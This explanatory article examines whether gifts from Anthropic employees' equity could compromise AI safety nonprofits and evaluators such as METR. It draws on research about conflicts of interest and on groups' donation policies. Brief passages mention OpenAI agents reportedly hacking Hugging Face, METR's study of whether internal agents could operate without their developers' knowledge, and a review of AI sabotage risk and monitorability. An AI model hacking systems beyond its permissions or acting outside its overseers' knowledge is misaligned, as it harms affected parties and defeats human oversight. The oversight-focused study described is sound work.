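| Candidates who favor AI safety rules | $401,250 to four campaigns by March 2026 |
| Super PACs that favor such rules | About $3 million from six people, January 2025 to June 2026 |
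| Charities of all kinds, through donated shares | Roughly $0.7 billion to $2 billion in August 2026, with no public breakdown |
| Safety testing and technical research groups | No public total |
| Pause advocacy groups | No public total |

The donors gave $401,250 to Alex Bores, Scott Wiener, Representative Valerie Foushee and the Colorado legislator Manny Rutinel, according to federal filings compiled by Transformer. These donors support regulation, but the table doesn't show whether they would fund a campaign to halt their employer's work.

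The August donations are hundreds of times larger than the political gifts, and they could stay hidden in donor-advised funds for years. A fund's provider must report which charities received grants, but it doesn't have to disclose which donor recommended each one. Outsiders who see $1 million go from such a fund to a testing group or to PauseAI US won't know whether it came from an Anthropic engineer unless somebody tells them.

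Some of the money will go to causes unrelated to AI, such as the health charities GiveWell recommends. Such a gift isn't evidence that a donor is avoiding Anthropic's critics, because she may not be funding any AI groups at all. The useful figure is the share of employees' donations to AI causes that goes to pause advocacy.

### The essay's predictions

The March essayist made three predictions that people can check by about March 2031, but admitted that they were imperfect tests of bias, because all three could come true for other reasons.

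| Prediction | Another way it could come true |
|---|---|
| Money from Anthropic equity makes up more than 40% of funding for AI safety nonprofits | The staff are rich enough to reach 40% whatever their motives |
| Groups that have called for binding limits on AI developers grow more slowly than AI safety funding as a whole | Donors with no stake in AI also find these groups unconvincing |
| METR's budget grows more slowly than those of testing groups closer to Anthropic | METR turns down money that the other groups accept |

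The 40% threshold is easier to reach than it sounds. If all other donors give AI safety nonprofits $300 million a year, Anthropic's staff would need to give $200 million a year to supply 40% of the total. That is less than 0.3% of the estimated $76 billion in staff pledges and matching shares. If the share price holds up, this prediction will probably come true, but that will be evidence of little except the staff's wealth.

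The prediction about groups that call for binding limits is closer to the real dispute, but growth rates can mislead when some groups are tiny. If PauseAI US went from $440,000 to its 2026 fundraising goal of $1 million, it would grow by 127%. A testing group that went from $20 million to $40 million would grow by only 100% but gain 36 times as much money. Critics would do better to compare each kind of group's gains in dollars, and to separate donors who have AI shares from donors who don't.

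The essayist also said the argument would be proved wrong if, by the same date, more than half of AI safety funding came from outside the industry and the groups it supports produced findings that led to binding limits on Anthropic. The first condition and the essayist's own prediction could both be true. If Anthropic equity supplied 45% of the money and people outside the industry supplied the other 55%, the essayist would be right about Anthropic's share, and the first condition would also be met.

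The result also depends on who counts as part of the industry. In early 2025, more than half of all philanthropic money for AI safety came from Good Ventures, which Dustin Moskovitz co-founded. Moskovitz made his fortune at Facebook but also invested in Anthropic, so a critic could count him as inside or outside the industry. The same is true of Tallinn.

Other funders have fewer financial ties to AI companies, and some are growing. The essayist mentions the British government's AI Security Institute and several large foundations, including Hewlett, MacArthur and Sloan. The Navigation Fund, funded by Jed McCaleb's cryptocurrency wealth, increased its grants from $4 million in its first year to more than $60 million by 2025. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave the Future of Life Institute $665 million. Such donors could keep critics of the AI companies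 well funded even if Anthropic's employees gave them nothing, but they would have to give far more than they do now to match the employees' pledges.

The condition about binding limits has a different problem, because lawmakers decide whether to act on a finding. A completely independent group could publish excellent evidence against Anthropic, and lawmakers could still vote against a limit. If Congress passed the law that Amodei has asked for, it would bind Anthropic, but that wouldn't show that the nonprofits were willing to oppose the company.

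Nobody can properly test the main prediction yet, because the lock-up prevents staff from selling most of their shares until the spring of 2027, and money in donor-advised funds can stay there much longer. If pause groups have received little from Anthropic's staff by then, the delay will be enough to explain it. The delay will be a weaker explanation in 2030, after staff have had several years to give.

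## Do organisations that take the money soften their criticism?

A charity that hopes for a grant from Anthropic's employees already has a reason to stay on good terms with them, even though they are not yet free to give most of the expected money.

Money from industry-linked donors could affect an organisation in three ways. Its staff could come to think better of the donor's company. They could keep their opinion but censor themselves in public. Or they could think and speak as before but lose credibility because outsiders suspect that the money has influenced them.

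### Money that hasn't arrived yet

One user of an effective altruism forum argued that the whole movement has a conflict of interest over Anthropic. Someone had estimated that people aligned with the movement might hold $5 billion to $30 billion or more of the company's equity. If members believe that estimate and hope the money will go to their causes, the user wrote, they may go easy on Anthropic, be especially hard on OpenAI, or tilt their policy proposals in Anthropic's favor. They may also hesitate to criticize Anthropic because a possible funder has ties to it, even if that funder wouldn't mind.

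A donor can discourage criticism without threatening anyone, or even giving anything. Suppose the head of a research group thinks there is a 10% chance that a critical blog post will cost the group a $5 million gift. The post then has an expected cost of $500,000, which is a lot for a blog post. If the head decides not to publish it, they may never find out whether the donor would have welcomed the criticism.

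Some charities are acting on the expected money before they have it. WFTV reports that in July 2026 Coefficient Giving raised its commitment to GiveWell to $1 billion, partly because it expected much more funding for this kind of work. GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households, has spent months preparing to grow. These groups work on poverty, however, and have little reason to criticize Anthropic.

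An adviser who works with large donors says fundraisers fairly often describe a project differently to suit a donor's values, for example by presenting a chicken welfare plan as climate work. One foundation employee noticed that after he took the job, people agreed with his ideas more and laughed more at his jokes. These are anecdotes, and flattering a donor is much less serious than hiding a finding. But a group that adjusts its pitch for a donor might also adjust what it publishes.

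### Charities that comment on regulations

US federal rulemaking provides better evidence. Before an agency finalizes a rule, it normally has to publish a draft and consider public comments. Companies and charities both comment, and officials may find a company's claims more credible if a charity with different interests agrees. *Hall of Mirrors* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2021) investigated whether charities' comments change after companies give them money.

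The researchers matched comments from 2003 to 2016 with the tax records of foundations linked to large US companies. Their sample included 892 companies that had commented at least once and 11,002 charities that had commented and received a grant from one of the foundations. In the year after a donation, a charity was 76% more likely to comment on a rule that its donor had also commented on.

The charities' comments also resembled those of their donors more than other charities' comments did. The economists checked that comments with similar wording did not express opposite opinions. The agency's discussion of the final rule was closer to a company's comment when a recent grantee of that company had also commented on the rule.

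Companies might donate to charities that already agree with them, so the economists compared each pair of company and charity with itself over time. Lasting agreement therefore can't explain why their comments became more similar just after a donation, but temporary agreement could, if a company gives money whenever a rule comes up on which the charity happens to share its view.

Bertrand and colleagues therefore consider two explanations. In "comments-for-sale", charities change what they say in return for money. In "comments facilitation", the money helps charities say what they already think. They point out that facilitation would require companies to target their gifts very precisely, but they don't rule it out. In their 2018 draft, they were less cautious, writing that companies seem to use grants to induce charities to make favorable comments.

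Grants that help a company's existing supporters comment can mislead regulators even though no charity changes its mind. Suppose ten charities support the company's position and ten oppose it, and four on each side can afford to comment. If the company's grants let four more supporters comment, the regulator hears from eight charities in favor and four against. A regulator who doesn't know about the grants will think the company has more support than it does.

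One of the cases they describe looks more like a change of position. The Coca-Cola Foundation gave $1 million, supposedly without conditions, to a US association of children's dentists. The association had called soft drinks "a significant factor" in tooth decay, but around the time of the gift it began to describe the evidence as "unclear". Outsiders can't tell whether the dentists had persuaded themselves that the evidence was unclear or were just being polite to a donor.

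Recipients can also resist donors' pressure. Electric utilities gave money to local chapters of the NAACP, the civil rights organization, and then asked the chapters to support rules that favored fossil fuels. The NAACP's national office published a paper denouncing the practice.

A large company has staff in Washington who follow the agencies every day and know when a friendly comment would be useful, but an Anthropic engineer who gives shares to a donor-advised fund probably isn't timing her gift to a bill. Facilitation seems the more likely danger with donors like her, because groups that already share her views will be able to afford more reports and more meetings with lawmakers. Even among companies, most giving seems to have no political purpose. *Tax-Exempt Lobbying* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2020) estimated that politics may motivate 6.3% of it.

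### Researchers with ties to the companies they study

Academics who study social media depend on the platforms for data and sometimes for money. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 papers from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. It looked for authors who had received funding from Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, worked there, or collaborated with their employees within the three to five years that the journals' disclosure rules cover.

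At least one author had such a tie in 49% of the papers, but only 20% of the papers revealed any tie. In 227 papers the authors declared that they had no competing interests, yet 42% of those papers had at least one author with a tie. Of the academics who edited some of these papers for the journals, 34% also had ties.

These figures show that ties are common and often undisclosed, but not that half of the research is biased, because a single paper written with a Google employee four years earlier counts as a tie. The true number of ties could also be higher. When the researchers checked editors' CVs, public records had revealed only 14% of the years in which a company had funded an editor.

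The papers' topics are more relevant to whether money softens criticism. Papers with industry ties were unusually common in research on how people share misinformation and unusually rare in research on how the platforms work, which seems more likely to produce findings that embarrass a platform. Bak-Coleman and colleagues say they can't tell whether the ties changed what researchers chose to study or the companies chose researchers whose interests already suited them.

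Funding could soften AI safety groups' criticism of AI companies even if no group withholds a finding. Suppose one group studies how criminals misuse chatbots and another studies whether Anthropic should be training its next model. If donors fund only the first, the public will hear more about criminals and less about Anthropic's decisions.

Conflicts of interest don't always produce bias, though. In *Does Conflict of Interest Lead to Biased Coverage?*, DellaVigna and Hermle studied film reviews in outlets whose parent companies also owned film studios. After accounting for differences in reviewers' tastes, they found no sign that *The Wall Street Journal* and other News Corp outlets favored 20th Century Fox films, or that *Time* and other Time Warner outlets favored Warner Bros. films. A critic who praises a terrible film may lose readers who go to see it. Readers of a report on an unreleased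 AI model can't check it in the same way, so a reviewer who is too favorable probably risks less damage to their reputation.

### Have AI safety groups gone easy on Anthropic?

The public evidence on AI safety groups is anecdotal. In some of these anecdotes, groups criticized Anthropic, or a funder with ties to it, despite taking money linked to the company.

The Anthropic investor Jaan Tallinn largely finances the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which supports PauseAI US. Holly Elmore of PauseAI US still accuses Coefficient Giving of serving Anthropic's interests. But Tallinn wants restrictions on AI, so she has little reason to fear that such criticism will offend him.

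Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, published Elmore's accusation against Coefficient and disclosed the funding in the same article. It also reported the charge that Karnofsky's argument for cheap safety measures is motivated reasoning. Reporting someone else's criticism is less risky than making one's own, but a publication that wanted to protect its funder could easily have left Elmore out.

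METR has also received money on the Survival and Flourishing Fund's recommendation. When it reviewed one of Anthropic's reports on the risk of sabotage by AI models, its questions helped the company discover that staff had miscommunicated about whether a training method might make the models' reasoning harder to monitor. METR also wrote that it had yet to see a rigorous plan for handling sabotage risk in the long run.

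An investigation of OpenAI is weaker evidence on this question. After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, the company brought in METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit to which Coefficient Giving had awarded about $36.6 million, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. If donors' ties to Anthropic influenced Redwood, they would give it a reason to be tough on OpenAI, so a tough investigation is no evidence that Redwood would be equally tough on Anthropic.

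These examples show that money linked to Anthropic doesn't always silence the people who receive it. They can't show how often it does, because the groups that stayed silent aren't on the list.

The best-documented example of restraint involves access to models rather than donations. In early 2026 METR studied whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start operating without their developers' knowledge. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and a lot of private information. METR acknowledges in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that its need for good working relationships affected the project's design and some decisions along the way.

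Any company could withdraw silently before approving the use of its private information. METR objected to companies' redactions only when it had a fairly strong reason to. It tried not to invite comparisons of the companies' safety. It also left out some unflattering claims that were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to our core assessment".

METR's admission is less damaging than it sounds, because any careful evaluator might leave out a claim that is hard to defend and beside the point. METR also stands by its conclusions. But people who need a company's cooperation may decide too quickly that an awkward claim is hard to defend. One reader commented that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. METR had the same reason to be polite to all four companies, so the episode doesn't suggest that it favored Anthropic.

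The claim that groups withhold criticism to please donors from Anthropic so far rests on suspicion, such as the forum user's, rather than on documented cases. Neither the suspicion nor the lack of documented cases is strong evidence, because this kind of silence is very hard to observe. A group that doesn't publish a criticism may lack proof, consider the point minor, prefer to raise it with the company privately, or fear losing a donor. Its own staff may not know which reason mattered most. Anyone who admitted to staying silent for fear of losing a donor would annoy the donor and lose readers' trust.

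METR's openness is valuable. If readers hold METR's admission against it and trust groups that have admitted nothing, other evaluators will learn to keep quiet about their own compromises.

### Losing trust without changing a word

A conflict of interest can hurt an organization even if it never softens its criticism. *The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas* (Barrios, Lancieri et al., 2025) reports a randomized survey of economists and a representative sample of the US public. The survey measured how much respondents trusted an economics paper when its authors had a financial, professional or ideological stake in the subject.

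Barrios and colleagues found that a conflict of interest reduced trust in a paper's findings by 28% on average, enough to lower a trust score of 7 out of 10 to about 5. They also estimated that readers value a conflicted paper 61% as much as an unconflicted one. They counted ideological stakes as conflicts too, so readers may also place less trust in a pause group that takes no industry money.

Scientists seem to react similarly outside surveys. *Do Conflict of Interests Disclosures Work?* reports that after new medical journal policies required some authors to reveal conflicts, other researchers cited those authors' earlier articles less, although the articles hadn't changed.

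Readers who can't check a funded group's work are reasonable to discount its findings, but this also hurts honest groups. If Anthropic's employees fund ten testing groups and two of them soften their criticism of the company, a reader who can't identify the two will discount all ten. A true warning from one of the other eight will then persuade fewer people.

The forum user thought the movement's financial ties would force its members to prove to policymakers that their proposals were free of Anthropic's influence, which would be hard in a technical field that changes quickly. The user also expected companies such as OpenAI to use the conflict of interest against the movement if lawmakers started listening to it more. The reader of jenn's post whom Transformer quoted similarly worried that critics could portray such groups as "something like a lobbying arm of Anthropic equity holders".

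The online essay *Who Funds the Watchdogs* compares AI safety groups that depend on Coefficient Giving to an institute that evaluates drugs with a drug company's money. The comparison is imperfect because Coefficient Giving isn't an AI company, but it is easy to understand and takes the groups several sentences to answer.

An evaluator can regain some trust by giving the company less control. According to Chicago Booth's *Conflicts of Interest Erode Trust in Research*, trust in a paper fell by about half when readers learned that the organization supplying the data had the right to review the results. Trust rose by 12% when they learned that the organization had waived this right.

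The four companies had no right to approve METR's public report, which was an improvement on some earlier deals, but they could still remove private information about themselves. In METR's *Sabotage Risk Report Opus 4.6 Review* (2026), which covers a single Anthropic model, the reviewers say they read the unredacted version of Anthropic's report, including the material that readers can't see. They judged whether Anthropic's stated reasons for the redactions were good and whether it had balanced its own interests fairly against the public's.

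### Whose money will they take?

Organizations that study or criticize AI companies have very different rules about donations. The table draws on the organizations' own statements, including *Our funding* from Epoch AI, which researches trends in AI capabilities. It also draws on March 2026 reporting by Transformer, a publication of the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism.

| Organization | Rule on money from AI companies and their staff |
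|---|---|
| METR | Refuses money from AI companies, and gifts that employees of frontier AI companies make or direct |
| Tarbell Center | Refuses money from frontier AI companies and, for now, personal gifts from their employees |
| Epoch AI | Accepts funding from large AI companies and signs contracts with them |
| PauseAI UK | Asks donors of more than £10,000 about major financial interests in AI, and its board approves large gifts |
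| Center for AI Safety, FAR AI, MIRI | No published policy on gifts from employees of frontier AI companies |

METR has become stricter about donations from AI companies' employees. In a fundraising post, its founder Elizabeth Barnes wrote that it was open to them as long as the donors weren't senior decision-makers and their gifts made up less than half of its funding. In March 2026 METR told Transformer that it refused money from companies, their executives and people it worked with on major decisions about risk, and that in practice it was usually stricter. METR's *Why donate?* now excludes gifts from all employees of frontier AI companies.

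METR tightened its rule as these employees were becoming extremely rich, so the ban could cost it a lot of money. That is fairly good evidence that its leaders care about independence. But the wording on METR's donation page may not cover an employee's gift to a pooled fund whose managers then choose METR. METR also accepts large amounts of free model use from the companies it evaluates.

The Tarbell Center's rule leaves a similar gap, because Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving, gets most of its money from Moskovitz and Tuna. They moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit in 2025, but WFTV reports that they haven't disclosed which one.

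The transfer removes their private gain, as a pledge does for an Anthropic employee. But the causes the nonprofit supports will still have more money if Anthropic's share price rises. Without knowing the nonprofit's name, outsiders can't check who controls the stake or whether groups that evaluate Anthropic might benefit from it. TNW reports that Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Semafor, "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation." Naming the nonprofit would help people judge his claim.

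Epoch AI takes a more open approach. It says most of its money comes from grants and donations, but it names Google as a funder and says it partnered with OpenAI to create a mathematics test for AI models. Readers who know this can discount its work, but earlier experiments on disclosure suggest that people often don't know by how much. The risk from company money is probably smaller for a group that mainly measures AI progress than for one that tells the public whether a model is safe, though a company may still prefer tests that make its models look impressive.

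PauseAI UK worries about a different kind of donor. Its director imagined an investor who wants the group to attack one AI company and spare its competitors, or one who hopes that talk of dangerous capabilities will raise share prices. The group therefore asks large donors where their money comes from and whether they are acting for someone else. The board returns a gift if the donor tries to influence the group's strategy. It also looks at advisers who recommend large donations, since they can have as much influence as the donors.

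But PauseAI UK lets donors stay anonymous to the public, and only its four board members, all longtime supporters of the cause, can examine the answers. Anonymity is useful because an AI company employee who wants to fund a pause campaign may fear her employer's reaction. It also means the public can't count such employees.

Outsiders can't tell which gifts a group would refuse if it has no published policy. The group may have careful private rules, or may never have received a gift that required any. The lack of a published policy also isn't a sign of loyalty to AI companies, since MIRI has none and wants AI development to stop.

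### When employees fund their company's reviewers

Anthropic's new safety policy calls for outside reviewers, a change that Karnofsky supports in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. But he has acknowledged that the company's employees could fund those reviewers. *EA as a Moloch nobody chose*, the March essay that predicted where the employees would give, raises the question of what happens if a company's workforce becomes the main funder of the organizations that oversee it.

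Suppose a reviewer with an annual budget of $10 million gets $6 million of it from 60 Anthropic employees, in equal gifts. If a harsh review led half of them to stop giving, the reviewer would lose $3 million, or 30% of its budget. No executive would have to ask them to stop, and each donor might sincerely think the review was unfair.

The forum user suggested separating donors who have ties to Anthropic from the people who choose grants. If employees gave to a fund with independent managers, no single donor could punish a reviewer. But the reviewer would still know where the fund's money came from, and the managers might worry that a controversial grant would discourage future gifts. Anthropic could also cap the share of a reviewer's budget that comes from Anthropic staff, but donor-advised funds would make the cap hard to enforce unless reviewers asked donors where they worked.

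Leif Wenar told Transformer that companies' overseers will struggle to resist competitive pressure unless some system of accountability covers the whole industry. If Anthropic alone adopted a limit, its rivals could still choose friendlier reviewers.

### What refusing the money costs

METR competes with AI companies for the same researchers. Barnes wrote that hiring was the main limit on its work, and that fundraising limited hiring because AI companies' pay was rising so fast. Because of its ban, METR gives up Anthropic employees' donations and the shares that the company would add to them.

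A ban at one organization can also make the whole field more dependent on industry-linked donors. Suppose two testing groups each have $20 million a year from independent foundations. One refuses money from AI company employees, and the other accepts $60 million of it. The first group's share of the field's spending falls from half to a fifth, and the second can hire away its researchers. AI company employees then provide 60% of the field's funding.

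PauseAI UK's director would prefer to name every donor, but the group has decided that it can't afford to. The director says much of the funding available to the group is offered only if the donor stays publicly anonymous, and the group urgently needs staff.

Groups that accept AI money also take a financial risk. TNW points out that if the value of AI companies fell, the budget for scrutinizing them would fall too, perhaps when the case for scrutiny was strongest. Governments could provide steadier funding, and METR already receives money from the UK's AI Security Institute. But Berger says government institutes in the US and UK have struggled to keep their staff.

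Refusing donations also does nothing about the pressure METR has described, which comes from depending on AI companies for access to their models. *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, an earlier statement, called METR's first evaluations informal pilots and said it had no formal agreements guaranteeing access. METR can replace an Anthropic employee's donation with money from a foundation, but only Anthropic can let it test Anthropic's unreleased models. As long as that access is voluntary, an evaluator that takes no money from the company still has a reason to avoid offending it.
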